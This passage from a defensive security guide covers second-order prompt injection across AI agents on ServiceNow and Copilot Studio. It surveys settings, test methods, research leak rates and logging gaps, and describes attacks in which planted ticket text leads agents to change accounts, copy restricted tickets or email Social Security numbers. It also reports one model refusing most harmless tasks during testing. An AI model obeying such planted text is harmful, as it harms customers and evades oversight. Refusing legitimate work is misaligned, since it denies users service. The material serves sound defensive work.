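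This second-hand account omits the wording of the requests and the number of failed attempts. Its opening summary also implies that permission to read salaries was enough to change them, which the rest of the article contradicts. Removing the function is useful regardless of those details, because an agent that answers questions about leave doesn't need a tool that changes pay. Without the tool, it can't change anyone's pay, even if the request comes from another agent acting on planted text, though no second agent appears in the account.

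Customers can also remove tools from ServiceNow's own built-in agents. ServiceNow added this option in Patch 10 of Zurich, which came before the two newest releases, Australia and Brazil. The table of past tool runs helps customers choose which tools to remove, because its 13 months of records should include even a job that runs once a year.

Narrowing a tool is often better than removing it. ServiceNow's *AiAgent*, a reference for developers, shows how to define a tool by one operation, one table and a list of columns. An agent that categorises tickets could have a tool that fills in only the category, the subcategory and the affected equipment. In Costello's test, the stolen text ended up in a ticket's description, and a tool like this couldn't have written it there. The record-management agent could still have done so, which is why a company has to narrow the tools of every agent that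 can edit the ticket.

Agents also tend to regain tools that were removed. Brazil includes an adviser that looks for work to automate and helps deploy new agents to do it. Cross reports that Casey advises treating a change to an agent like a change to any other business software, with version records, a test and formal approval.

### Separating teams and turning off discovery

On ServiceNow, an administrator can separate agents that share a team by assigning them to different chat assistants. ServiceNow's *Select channels and status for an AI agent* lists choosing which assistants can invoke an agent as part of the last setup step. The wholesale firm could offer ticket summaries in one assistant and account changes in another. The result depends on which agents share a team, as the example of twelve agents showed.

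Employees would then have to pass a customer's request from one assistant to the other themselves. This is a nuisance, but an employee who has to retype a request for a new address will at least read it.

Separated agents may still be connected through the assistant panel, which is separate from the chatbot, and through memory. According to ServiceNow's developer reference, a developer can put an agent in the panel alone or in both the panel and the chatbot, so agents in different chat assistants may still share the panel. In the Australia release, ServiceNow agents store memories of past interactions and use them in later ones by default. ServiceNow doesn't say whether a memory from one agent can reach an agent in another team. A company that doesn't need the memory feature can turn it off.

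Turning off discovery takes some care, because the settings page has four similar switches for each agent. According to ServiceNow, they work as follows.

- "Active" makes the agent available in conversations.
- "Discoverable" lets a user's words start it.
- "Visible" includes it when a user asks to see everything on offer.
- "Promoted" suggests it to users.

Making an agent invisible therefore leaves it discoverable, and being discoverable also appears to be what lets agents enlist one another. Turning that setting off is safe for an agent that employees reach only through a fixed workflow, but employees who start an agent by typing what they want will lose that option. Unused agents should also be inactive, since the BodySnatcher attack could run any active agent.

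An administrator can also stop the whole chatbot from using agents by setting the property `sn_nowassist_va.router_redirect_va_agentic` to "NEVER". The chatbot will still answer questions, so this suits a company that wants nothing more from it. By default, the platform decides when to use agents.

Administrators who follow older instructions may not recognise the names on their screens. ServiceNow's *Highlights for all Brazil features and products*, updated in November 2026, describes a redesigned AI Agent Studio, the tool for building and configuring agents, and labels the old one "legacy". Now Assist Center has become AI Admin Center, and the name Otto is replacing Now Assist in much of the product. The highlights for AI Agent Studio don't mention any change to the discovery defaults, so it is safest to assume that publishing an agent still makes it discoverable, and to check each one.

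### Supervised execution and the setting that overrides it

Under supervised execution, a person must approve a tool's action before it runs. At the wholesale firm, the accounts agent would stop and ask the manager before changing the address. ServiceNow recommends this setting for agents that can take sensitive or critical actions.

An administrator chooses the mode when adding a tool to an agent. ServiceNow stores the mode for each pairing of agent and tool, so the same tool can need approval in one agent and run without it in another. A review therefore needs to check the tool's mode in every agent that uses it.

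The developer reference calls the modes "copilot" and "autopilot". Copilot, which appears to be the supervised mode, is the default, and ServiceNow also makes it the default for whole workflows. But the reference's main example is an agent that searches the web for news and saves articles to a database, with both tools on autopilot. The agent reads strangers' text and writes to company records without human approval. The harm may be small because the table holds only news, but a developer who copies the example for a more important table also copies the autopilot setting.

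The property `sn_aia.enable_usecase_tool_execution_mode_override` can cancel these choices. When it is true, workflows can run fully autonomously, even if some of their tools would otherwise wait for a person. It is false by default in the Zurich and Australia releases, but an administrator should confirm that it is still false before relying on any approval. If someone has set it to true, they probably did so to keep a workflow from stopping, and setting it back to false will make that workflow wait again.

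Approval also requires a person whom the agent can ask. When a new ticket or a schedule starts an agent, no user is in the conversation, so the company has to find out where the approval request goes. Cross suggests having the agent draft the action and put it in a queue for review, but the customer then waits until somebody opens the queue.

Requests that arrive through another company's software may follow different approval rules. Zuora, which sells billing software, has a supervised mode in which users approve every change its own AI proposes. For changes that come through its MCP connection, Zuora leaves approval to the outside AI tool, so a customer who turns on supervised mode also has to check how that tool handles approval.

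### What the reviewer sees

A person can reject a harmful request only if something about it looks wrong. The table below shows a hypothetical, bare approval message for each of three attacks.

| Attack | A bare request for approval | What would give the attack away |
|---|---|---|
| Changing another customer's address | Change the delivery address on account B? | Customer A asked for this in a ticket |
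| Copying a restricted ticket | Update the description of INC0000002? | The new text comes from INC0000001, which the author of INC0000002 can't open |
| Granting the admin role | Give this user the admin role? | The administrator asked only to categorise a ticket |

The role attack is the easiest to catch, because nobody expects to grant a role while sorting tickets. The ticket copy is much harder to catch, because the administrator's request already requires the agent to update INC0000002 with a category. Even a reviewer who reads the whole description may not recognise a paragraph copied from another ticket. Requiring approval to read tickets would add an earlier check, but the request to open INC0000001 could look like ordinary research, and approving every read would make the agent nearly useless.

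The address change falls in between. A manager who asked for a summary has reason to wonder why an account needs editing. But planted text can supply an explanation, for example that the customer's record is out of date and must be corrected before the summary can be completed. If the agent writes the approval message, it may repeat that explanation.

A useful approval message would contain the exact change, the user's original request and the name of whoever wrote the text that led to the change. Ordinary software should fill in these details from the records, because an agent that has read planted text can't be trusted to describe its own reasons. The writer's name is the hardest to supply, since the platform has to track where text came from as it passes between agents. Without that name, the reviewer, much like the accounts agent, sees a reasonable request and no sign that a stranger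 made it.

### How many approvals a person can check

Suppose a company's agents take 400 actions a day that change records or send messages, and carefully checking each one takes 20 seconds. Checking them all takes about 2.2 hours a day. If only 40 of the actions follow text from outsiders, checking just those takes about 13 minutes.

Checking fewer requests also helps keep reviewers from approving them out of habit. If one harmful request arrives every 20 working days, it is one in 8,000 for a person who checks everything and one in 800 for a person who checks only the 40. Both rates are low enough to be a concern, because someone who has found nothing wrong for weeks will tend to click through. But 13 minutes of checking is short enough to do properly, and reviewers have a reason to look closely at a request that came from a stranger.

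Picking out the 40 is difficult. Labels that record where data came from would identify them, but ServiceNow's setting depends on the agent and the tool, not on the text behind a request. A company could approximate the labels with two accounts agents that have the same editing tool. One agent would take requests that began with a customer's message, and its tool would need approval. The other would take requests typed by employees, and its tool would run without approval. This second agent must be in a different team from every agent that reads outsiders' text, or planted text could get a request sent to it. It also must not read shared records such as the account notes, which may contain text from customers.

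Some advice on reducing approvals makes the problem of habit worse. For another of its agent products, which handles technical incidents and routine checks, Microsoft recommends starting in review mode for two to four weeks. Customers can then let the agent act alone wherever they have consistently approved its proposals. This is a reasonable test of whether the agent does ordinary work well, but it shows little about how the agent responds to planted text. There may have been no attack during those weeks, and a reviewer who approves everything out of habit produces the same record as one who checks carefully. Microsoft does recommend keeping review for production incidents and security alerts.

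The load will probably grow. ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, predicts 2.5 agents for every human in the near future (Kobie, 2026, *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount*). If each agent asked for 20 approvals a day, every employee would have 50 to check, which would take about 17 minutes at the same pace. Paul Fipps, who runs the company's customer operations, said some clients "can't rely on humans" to keep agents in check (Burleigh, 2026, *Top ServiceNow exec on clients delivering ‘life-changing’ results with AI agents*). Fipps has an interest in saying so because ServiceNow sells software for that purpose, but the arithmetic is consistent with his claim. A company with hundreds of approvals a day should go back to the first three steps before hiring more reviewers.

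### Who may invoke an agent

An invocation ACL controls who can start an agent, but doesn't limit what the agent does once it is running. The agent's actions depend on its tools, its run-as identity and any role masking. ServiceNow says people commonly mistake these ACLs for controls on what an agent does.

Costello's test showed that restricting the agents to administrators would be a mistake. Access should go to the people whose work requires the agents.

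ServiceNow lets administrators open each agent to anyone who has logged in, to users with particular roles, or to the public. With the role option, a user needs only one of the listed roles, so adding a common role opens the agent to everyone who has it. An administrator who wants users to meet every condition has to create a stricter kind of rule in the platform's main ACL table.

These ACLs can also block a call from one agent to another. ServiceNow checks each component's ACL against the run-as identity of the component before it. If the summarising agent runs on its own limited account, and the accounts agent requires a role that account lacks, the platform should refuse the call. If the summarising agent runs as the manager, the call goes through. As with inherited roles, a company should test whether this check also applies to agents that find each other through discovery.

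The remaining gap is agents that have no ACL of their own. When ServiceNow introduced ACLs for agents, workflows and three related component types, anything without its own rule was open by default. ServiceNow's *Deny-by-default ACL configuration* acknowledges that this meant "expanding the platform attack surface". New systems on the Australia release deny access to any agent or workflow that has no rule of its own. Systems upgraded from earlier releases keep the open default until an administrator opts in to the new one.

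The May 2026 page describes new systems as "freshly reset", while the September page describes them as "newly activated". An administrator can check a system's default in the wildcard rules, which apply to agents and workflows with no rule of their own. If the "Security Attribute" field in those rules contains "Never", the system denies access by default.

Opting in will stop any agent that relies on the open default. AI Agent Studio displays a warning for each agent or workflow without an ACL, so an administrator can write the missing rules before opting in. Most of these agents probably predate Yokohama Patch 6 and Zurich Patch 1. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, says builders have had to choose access settings before saving an agent since those patches, and he recommends reviewing older agents.

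### The matching settings in Copilot Studio

A Copilot Studio agent can connect only to Copilot Studio agents in its own environment, so environments separate agents much as teams do in ServiceNow. A company can therefore build its public-facing agents in one environment and agents with valuable tools in another. Within an environment, four settings matter most.

- **Connections.** The setting "Let other agents connect to and use this one" is on by default. Turning it off protects an agent from every other agent, including any that has a good reason to use it. If one legitimate agent needs the connection, moving the pair to an environment of their own is safer than leaving it open to everyone.
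- **Conversation history.** Clearing the box "Pass conversation history to this agent" limits the second agent to the task it receives. Like any private context, this keeps out some planted text but can also hide evidence of an attack.
- **Tool authentication.** Tools that employees use should run with the end user's credentials, not the maker's.
- **Sharing.** Microsoft notes that people who use the main agent may also need access to the connected one for it to work. Sharing the connected agent widely for that reason could also let more employees connect agents of their own.

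Changes to a connected agent take effect for its callers only after somebody publishes them. If an administrator removes an email tool from an agent and forgets to publish, other agents can still send email through the old version.

### Who should bear the burden of safe defaults

Vendors have serious reasons for permissive defaults. ServiceNow kept its old open rules on upgraded systems so that agents built before the access controls existed would keep running. If it had tightened them overnight, help desks could have stopped working, and some customers would have put off upgrades that contained other security fixes. A new customer who has to approve every connection may also decide that the product doesn't work.

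But customers who never look at the setting get the default, and they can't be expected to look for connections they don't know about. The current arrangement also gives the stronger rule to new systems, which have few agents and little data, while companies that have used the platform for years keep the weaker rule, even though they probably have more of both.

ServiceNow requires human approval for tools unless a builder changes that setting, and it leaves the override off by default. But in the Australia release, its filter for AI conversations doesn't check calls to tools connected through MCP unless an administrator turns that check on.

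Vendors can secure old systems without breaking them. ServiceNow's Brazil release lets customers restrict Basic Authentication, an older way of logging in with a username and password, after a tracking period that identifies the legitimate users. Vendors could do the same for agents by recording which ones call each other over a few months, showing the list to an administrator and blocking all other connections between agents on a fixed date. ServiceNow can afford this work, since Fortune (2026) reported that its security and risk division passed $1 billion in annual contract value in 2025.

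Customers can't leave the whole job to vendors, because a vendor doesn't know which fields strangers can write to or whether a given customer may change a given address. Vendors should keep agents apart until someone connects them, and customers should decide which connections their work needs. For now, an administrator who upgrades ServiceNow should compare the old system's settings with those of a new one, since the upgrade leaves open some things that a new system closes.

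## Testing the system and reading the results

New settings don't always do what an administrator expects, so a company should attack its own system before relying on them. It should also interpret the results carefully, because an attack that fails a hundred times may still succeed the next day.

### How OMNI-LEAK measured the attack

Few experiments follow a second-order injection from the planted text to the harm. *OMNI-LEAK*, by Naik and colleagues, does. When a privileged user asked a harmless question, a database agent read text planted in a public table. The orchestrator then had a notification agent email employees' Social Security numbers to the attacker.

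The researchers wrote ten attack texts. Some told the agent that it had to send the numbers before it could answer the question, much as Costello's text did on ServiceNow. Others cited a company rule or demanded a fixed format for the answer, and one combined all three approaches. Naik and colleagues tried each text with and without the names of the database's tables, using five harmless questions and three sizes of database, and repeated each combination ten times:

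10 texts × 2 versions × 5 questions × 3 databases × 10 repeats = 3,000 runs per model

A run counted as a leak only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address. If the agents fetched the numbers but sent them to the wrong address, the run counted as a failed attack. The results therefore understate how often the agents obeyed the planted text.

The table shows how many questions it took, on average, to produce one leak. Each range covers the three databases.

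| Model | Attacker knows the table names | Attacker doesn't know them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 on the smallest database, no leaks on the others | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

Elsewhere the paper gives 13 instead of 9 for GPT-4.1 mini, but the order of the models is the same with either figure. Keeping the table names secret helped only a little, and the size of the database made no consistent difference.

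These averages hide large differences between the texts. With GPT-4.1, the smallest database and no inside knowledge, the ten texts averaged one leak per 42 questions. The text that combined all three approaches averaged one per ten, so the overall average understates the risk from an attacker who finds that text.

### What changed when the agents changed

Naik and colleagues also added two agents to the system, one for writing reports and one for scheduling meetings. When the attacker didn't know the table names, Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked less than half as often as before. GPT-4.1 mini hardly changed, and GPT-4.1 leaked more often on two databases and less often on the third. Neither new agent gave the attacker a better way to get the numbers out, so these results don't show that adding agents is safe.

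Changing the attacker's goal had a much clearer effect. In one set-up the researchers removed the notification agent and changed the planted instruction from emailing the private data to copying it into the public table. Claude Sonnet 4, which had never emailed the data in 3,000 runs, copied it for about one in ten questions when the attacker knew the table names. The researchers suspect that training had made the model less likely to send data to unfamiliar email addresses, but they didn't test this. Costello's attack also ended with a copy, so a help desk that tested only for outgoing email could pass and still be open to that attack.

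The leak rate also depended on which model ran each agent. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini in the other agents, the system leaked once in every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1 mini had reworded the planted instruction, and the orchestrator no longer detected it as an attack. With the models swapped, the system leaked at most once in 84 questions. A company that pays for a strong orchestrator but saves money on the agents that read tickets may therefore gain little protection.

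### Why other experiments report higher rates

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested a system of six agents that analysed companies' financial filings. They tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 texts for each. Attacks that travelled in messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time. "Cascading" attacks, which made the orchestrator misdirect work, corrupt the combined result or keep running, succeeded 28% of the time.

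These results don't show that this system was several times weaker than the one in *OMNI-LEAK*. Paul and Nandy counted a success whenever an agent acted outside its permitted role. If the database agent fetched the Social Security numbers but sent them to the wrong address, they would count the run as a success, while Naik and colleagues would count it as a failure. Paul and Nandy also tested each attack on three models, all from 2024, reported only the highest rate, and rewrote texts that failed in early rounds.

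They then added four defences, which had these effects on the two kinds of attack.

| Defence | Attacks between agents | Cascading attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the system messages only | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of their origin | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checks on everything entering or leaving an agent | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited to each agent's role | 31% | 16% |
| Alerts for unusual messages between agents | 24% | 4.5% |
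| All four | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The paper reports that the four defences together cut the success rate across all 14 kinds of attack from 31.2% to 4.2%. Its results for the separate categories average about 3.2%, so the 4.2% figure appears to be slightly wrong. A larger problem is that the researchers refined their attack texts against the original system and didn't rewrite them to beat the new defences.

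The result for signed messages should also be read with caution. Paul and Nandy explain that injected text can't forge a signature, but a reading agent that obeys planted text signs the harmful request with its own key. When Safin and colleagues tested an attacker who held the signing key, signatures alone gave no protection, but a separate check of whether the policy allowed the action stopped every unsafe task.

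### Results for current models

Newer models resist known attacks much better than older ones. In a public competition that Gray Swan designed with British and American government institutes, participants made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents and succeeded against every model. By autumn 2026, attacks reused from that competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that investigated whether stronger attackers could still succeed.

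Their attacker consisted of 16 agents in eight teams, which shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents had up to 320 tries at making a model call a tool unrelated to the user's task. Against attacks by older Gemini models, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario for the first 150 tries. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, it resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 tries and in 66% after all 320. The stronger attacker was better at making the unrelated call look necessary for the user's task, which was also how Costello's text worked.

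These figures overstate the risk to Google's customers in one respect, because the researchers turned off every protection outside the model. They also measure a single agent's next step, not a handover to another agent.

The *FrontierBreach* benchmark uses longer business tasks. It comes from PromptArmor, a company that sells protection against these attacks. Attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2, with margins of error of about two to four percentage points.

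Peters-Gill and colleagues, whose attacks on teams of agents all failed against GPT-5.5, also reran the *OMNI-LEAK* attack on GPT-5.2 with CaMeL protecting each agent. They saw no leaks, but they did only five runs.

A company can't estimate its rate of second-order injection from the model's name, because the success rate also depends on where the model is used. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model since superseded. All 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% within 200 attempts. None of these figures measures second-order injection on a business platform.

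### What one success in 500 means

Naik and colleagues warn that even a rate of 1 in 500 could expose a company with 100 employees within five days. They appear to assume that each employee asks one question a day that brings up the planted text. If the attack works with probability *p* each time, and each time is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* exposed questions is

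1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *p* = 1/500 and 100 exposed questions a day, the chance of at least one success is 63% after five days and 95% after 15. The table shows how this chance changes with the success rate.

| Success rate per exposed question | After 1 day | After 5 days | After 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 500 | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 2% | 10% | 26% |

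Only questions that lead an agent to read the planted text give the attacker a chance. If the wholesale firm's agents read each ticket once, one planted ticket gives the attacker one chance, however many other questions employees ask. But the attacker can file more tickets, and text planted in account notes that an agent opens every day gives the attacker a new chance every day.

It is also doubtful that the attempts are independent. Suppose one of ten attack texts works 1 time in 50 and the other nine never work. The average is still 1 in 500, but an attacker who plants one of the ten at random has only about a 10% chance of success after five days, while an attacker who knows which text works is almost certain to succeed. A company should therefore calculate the risk from the most successful text it found as well as from the average.

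The 1 in 500 figure comes from *OMNI-LEAK*, where o4-mini leaked once in 500 runs on the smallest database when the attacker knew the table names. One leak in 500 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 90.

### What a clean result means

When every attack fails, the true rate may still be above zero. The chance that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

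*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large

| Runs without a success | Rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |

Ruling out a rate above 1 in 500 therefore takes 1,500 clean runs. The bound also applies separately to each route. If a company spreads 300 runs over ten routes, each route gets 30, and a rate of nearly 10% on any one could go unnoticed.

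*Método Reprodutível para Avaliar a Resiliência de Agentes LLM*, a Brazilian study by da Silva, Messias and colleagues, shows how much test results depend on the attack texts. A single agent had to summarise a public tender notice, and an attachment told it to find a secret file and include its contents in the summary. The researchers ran each of ten attack texts 30 times on each of three Claude models. Sonnet 4.5 leaked the secret in 185 of 300 runs, Haiku 4.5 in 126, and Opus 4.8 in none.

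By the formula, the result for Opus 4.8 is consistent with an attack success rate of up to 1%. The paper gives 1.3% because it uses a two-sided interval. But three of the ten texts failed against every model, so 90 of the 300 runs revealed little about Opus 4.8. Counting only the other 210 raises the upper limit to 1.4%. Opus 4.8 also helped write the attacks, and the researchers point out that it may have missed its own weaknesses. More runs with the same texts would not show how it would respond to a better one.

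### A safe way to test

A company can test its own agents without endangering its data or its customers.

1. Build a copy of the system with the same agents, models, teams, roles, access rules and approval settings. Fill it with invented records, remove every key or login that reaches a live system, and direct all outgoing email to a mailbox the testers control.
2. Add marker data. To test for a leak, put a unique made-up code in a restricted record. To test for a harmful change, create an invented customer whose details should stay the same.
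3. Take the dangerous routes from the company's list and write at least one test for each.
4. Run the ordinary request for each route with no planted text, to see what the agents do anyway.
5. Plant the text and start the agents as an employee would. Repeat the run many times, with several wordings of both the text and the request.
6. Have testers study the failures and rewrite the texts.
7. Bypass the reading agent, and make the harmful request directly to the acting agent and its tools.
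8. Check that the agents still complete their normal work.

To test the route from a web form to another customer's address, the wholesale firm would invent two customers, A and B, and file a ticket as A asking to change B's address. A test account with the support manager's roles would then ask the agent for a summary of new tickets, and a program would compare B's address with the original. The testers therefore don't have to rely on the agent's answer, which could wrongly report success or failure.

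Da Silva and colleagues used the same approach for leaks. They put a fake secret in a temporary folder, blocked outside connections, and used a program to check the agent's answer for the exact secret. In a system with several agents, the program should also search every record and mailbox the attacker could read. The fake secret should be a code that an agent would copy exactly, because an exact-text search misses paraphrases.

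#### Runs without planted text

*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) shows why step 4 matters. In one of its simulated workplaces, a user asked an agent for information, and the agent passed the request to a specialist agent with wider access. Nobody planted any text, but in 70 of 90 runs restricted information, such as employees' performance ratings, reached a user who wasn't allowed to see it. This happened with all ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra. The specialist could have asked what the user was allowed to see, but never did.

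A company that skipped this step might blame such a leak on planted text and buy a filter, even though any employee could get the same information by asking.

#### How far each attack got

For every run, testers should record whether the planted text reached the reading agent, whether that agent asked for help, whether the acting agent received the request, and whether its tool ran. In da Silva and colleagues' experiment, Opus 4.8 opened the file in 22 of the 300 runs but never revealed the secret, so someone who looked only at the final answers would miss those 22 runs.

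If the system asks a person to approve the attacker's action, the agents have already obeyed the injected instruction, so testers should count that run separately from runs in which the agents refused. To test the approval step, the company can mix this approval request with ordinary ones and see whether a reviewer rejects it.

#### Attackers who adapt

NIST advises adapting agent-hijacking tests to the system under test. Small changes in wording can greatly affect the results. When da Silva and colleagues presented the same request as a note to the system instead of an authentication code, Haiku 4.5's leak rate fell from 97% to 13%. A tester who started with the weaker wording would think the agent much safer than it was.

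Free tools may not be strong enough for this testing. Kurakin and colleagues found only one open-source adaptive attacker they could rerun. It succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Google's other protections on, in 2 of 80 scenarios, while their own attacker succeeded in 6 within 25 tries.

Testers should keep the search for better attack texts separate from measuring how often they work. They can rewrite texts for a fixed number of attempts, then stop and run each finished text at least 30 times without changing it. The company then knows how much effort it took to find a working attack and how often that attack works.

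#### Bypassing the reading agent

Step 7 tests what would happen if the reading agent obeyed an injected instruction, which no number of clean runs can show. Safin and colleagues replaced the agent that reviewed tasks with a program that approved everything. The system carried out every unsafe task when the other checks were off, but none when an independent policy check was on.

At the wholesale firm, a tester would call the tool that changes addresses, give A's ticket as the source of the request, and name B's account. A rule in ordinary software produces the same result each time, so a few runs with different accounts and fields are enough to show whether it works. If the change goes through, only the agents' resistance to planted text protects the route, and the company needs hundreds of runs to estimate that resistance. Adding the rule is usually a better use of the effort.

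#### Normal work

An agent can pass a security test by refusing every task, including harmless ones. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiment, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks with no attack present. The researchers suspect that it recognised a well-known security benchmark. The marker records should therefore look like the company's real ones, because agents that recognise a test may behave more cautiously than they do in normal use.

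Defences can also affect safety and usefulness in opposite directions. Safin and colleagues added an agent that removed forged approvals from documents before the reviewing agent read them. The share of legitimate tasks that the system wrongly blocked fell from 49% to 7%. But without the forgeries as a warning sign, the reviewing agent approved 4% of the unsafe tasks, up from none. The policy check still stopped those tasks, but in a system without one, the added agent would have increased usefulness and reduced safety.

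### How many runs to make

Three hundred clean runs per route are a reasonable minimum where the models' resistance is the only protection. Routes that could send data out of the company or grant an admin role should have 1,500. At one minute per run, 1,500 runs take 25 hours, so software can complete them over a weekend.

One successful injection is enough to show that a route is open. Rewording the agent's instructions until the success rate falls from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500 only delays a successful attack. Removing a tool, separating the agents or adding a rule to the tool closes the route, even to attack texts that haven't been written yet.

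### When to test again

A test result applies to the system as it was when tested. ServiceNow sometimes upgrades its default models, so a customer's agents may start using a different model without the customer having chosen it. A newer model isn't necessarily safer. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, found that attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against GPT-5-Nano, the smallest of the three.

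| Change | What to test |
|---|---|
| A new model, including an upgrade by the vendor | Every dangerous route, with new attempts to adapt the texts |
| A new agent, tool, team or connection | Any routes it creates |
| A new web form, mailbox or data import | Every route that starts there |
| A change to roles, accounts or approvals, or a platform upgrade | Direct requests to every powerful tool, then the routes where one succeeds |
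| A repair | The repaired route, its neighbours and normal work |
| A newly published attack, or six months without a test | The highest-ranked routes, with new texts |

Tests of repairs need particular care. Ma and colleagues fixed the leak in their simulated workplace by passing the user's permissions along with each request. In 20 new runs, no restricted information leaked and the agents completed the task every time. Twenty clean runs are still consistent with a leak rate of up to 14%, so the strongest evidence for the repair is how it works. Across all five workplaces they repaired, the original failures returned in 3 of 100 runs, and a fresh inspection produced 30 other findings, 14 of which the researchers classed as further interaction risks.

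## Detecting an attack and cleaning up after it

Even thorough tests can miss a route, so a company also has to be able to recognise a real attack, which is hard with ordinary logs. After the attack on the wholesale firm, the history of the other customer's account would contain one new entry, showing that the support manager used the accounts agent to change the delivery address. The entry looks normal because the manager is allowed to edit accounts and the firm approved the agent. The customer who caused the change appears only in another table, as the author of a ticket, and may not appear there either if the web form's service account created the ticket.

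An investigator who relied on that line would suspect the manager, who remembers asking only for a summary. Separate accounts for agents help a little, because a log could then name the agent instead of a person. Some Copilot Studio agents can now have their own Microsoft 365 accounts, according to Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* (2026). On-behalf-of authorization can add the chain of agents, but neither measure adds the customer.

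### What a log has to join together

To trace the change back to the ticket, an investigator needs five kinds of information, all stored under one run number:

- the user's original request;
- every record an agent read, with its author and its text at that moment;
- every call from one agent to another, with the message it carried;
- the identity each agent and tool used;
- every tool call, with the values the agent filled in and the result.

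The log should store the text as the agent read it, because an attacker who can edit the ticket can delete the instructions afterwards. Records that agents write should also include the run number. If a planted request sits in a customer's account notes for a week before another agent acts on it, investigators can use the number to find the run that wrote it.

In such a log, the attack on the wholesale firm might look like this. Customer A wrote the ticket, and customer B's address changed.

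| Time | Event | Account used | Who wrote the text or request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 17:41 | Ticket 4127 arrives | The web form's service account | Customer A |
| Tuesday 09:02:10 | The assistant gets a request to summarise new tickets | Support manager | Support manager |
| 09:02:14 | The summarising agent reads tickets 4121 to 4127 | Support manager | Seven customers, including A |
| 09:02:19 | The summarising agent asks the accounts agent to change B's address | Support manager | Summarising agent |
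| 09:02:23 | The accounts agent's tool changes the address | Support manager | Accounts agent |
| 09:02:31 | The manager gets a summary | Support manager | Summarising agent |

On Thursday, B complains that a delivery never came. The investigator starts from the address change and follows its run number back to the request, which asked only for a summary. The agent had just read seven tickets, and only ticket 4127 mentions B's account.

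The order of events doesn't prove that the ticket caused the change, because an agent can also make a mistake unprompted. But the ticket contains an instruction to make exactly this change, and testers can check the link by running the ticket again in a copy of the system. The investigator should then search forward from the ticket for every other run that processed it, because there may be more damage than B complained about.

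Asking the agent why it acted is less useful. Copilot Studio can display a rationale for a tool call, but Microsoft's *Review agent activity* says that AI generates the rationale on demand and that it might be wrong. An investigator can use it as a lead but not as evidence.

### The missing calls in Copilot Studio

Zenity Labs found a gap in the activity logs of Connected Agents that matters most after an attack. When a public-facing agent called a sales agent, only the public agent's page recorded the call. Someone investigating a strange email from the sales agent would open that agent's page, find no record of the call, and be unable to tell from there which agent had requested the email.

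Microsoft has only partly closed this gap. As of May 2026, its guide to the activity page doesn't mention calls from connected agents. The page lists only the viewer's own interactions with an agent and those where the agent used the viewer's credentials, so it is a poor place to look for an attack that came through a colleague's session.

The calls do appear in other places. LevelBlue's *Monitoring Agents and SaaS AI Platforms with Microsoft Agent 365 [Part 1]*, from a company that sells security monitoring, describes a table in Microsoft's Defender software called CloudAppEvents, which has separate fields for the calling agent and the called agent. Microsoft's *Open the Hood* says that conversation transcripts also record handovers between agents. On 18 November, Microsoft's *Unified agent observability with end-to-end tracing in Azure Monitor* (2026) named Copilot Studio among the products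 whose teams "are addressing this need" for records that cover several agents, which suggests the work is unfinished.

A company can check its system by having one agent call another and then looking for both agents in the CloudAppEvents table. LevelBlue's table stayed empty for days because one connector was off, even though the system was accepting the data.

Some activity never reaches the table. Microsoft lists these limits on what Copilot Studio sends:

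- It records only sessions in which the user has logged in.
- It leaves out agents that serve several organisations and agents with names longer than 42 characters.
- It shortens long tool arguments and results, and redacts sensitive data.

The login limit is the most serious, because an agent that anyone can use without logging in is among the most exposed to attackers. The shortening could also leave planted text near the end of a long ticket out of the log. Microsoft's separate audit log is no substitute, because it contains only details such as the user, the time and a transcript's ID, not the conversation.

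Audit logs have also missed changes to an agent's settings. Knowles (2026) reports in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* that in September 2025 an editor could remove an agent's login requirement, turn off its detailed logging and publish the result without leaving the audit records that Microsoft had documented. Microsoft fixed this by October. In later tests by Knowles's employer Datadog, which sells monitoring software, changes to the login and logging settings again sometimes went unrecorded. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it couldn't reproduce the problem. An attacker who plants instructions normally can't edit agents unless they have gained an admin role. Comparing each agent's settings with a saved copy every week would catch such a change even if the audit log missed it.

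### Hunting queries and alerts

Microsoft publishes ready-made searches, called hunting queries, for ten common mistakes it sees in customers' agents. They include queries for agents that can email an address the model chooses, published agents that use their maker's credentials, and published agents that nobody has used for 30 days. These queries find weak settings before an attack but don't detect an attack in progress.

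For that, an analyst has to search what the agents did. Microsoft's sample query simply lists every call to an agent, model or tool, which is far too much to read. A company that has listed its dangerous routes can narrow the search to calls from agents that read outsiders' text to agents with powerful tools. Adapted from LevelBlue's example, the query could look like this:

```
let readers = dynamic(["ticket-agent-id", "email-agent-id"]);
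let actors = dynamic(["accounts-agent-id"]);
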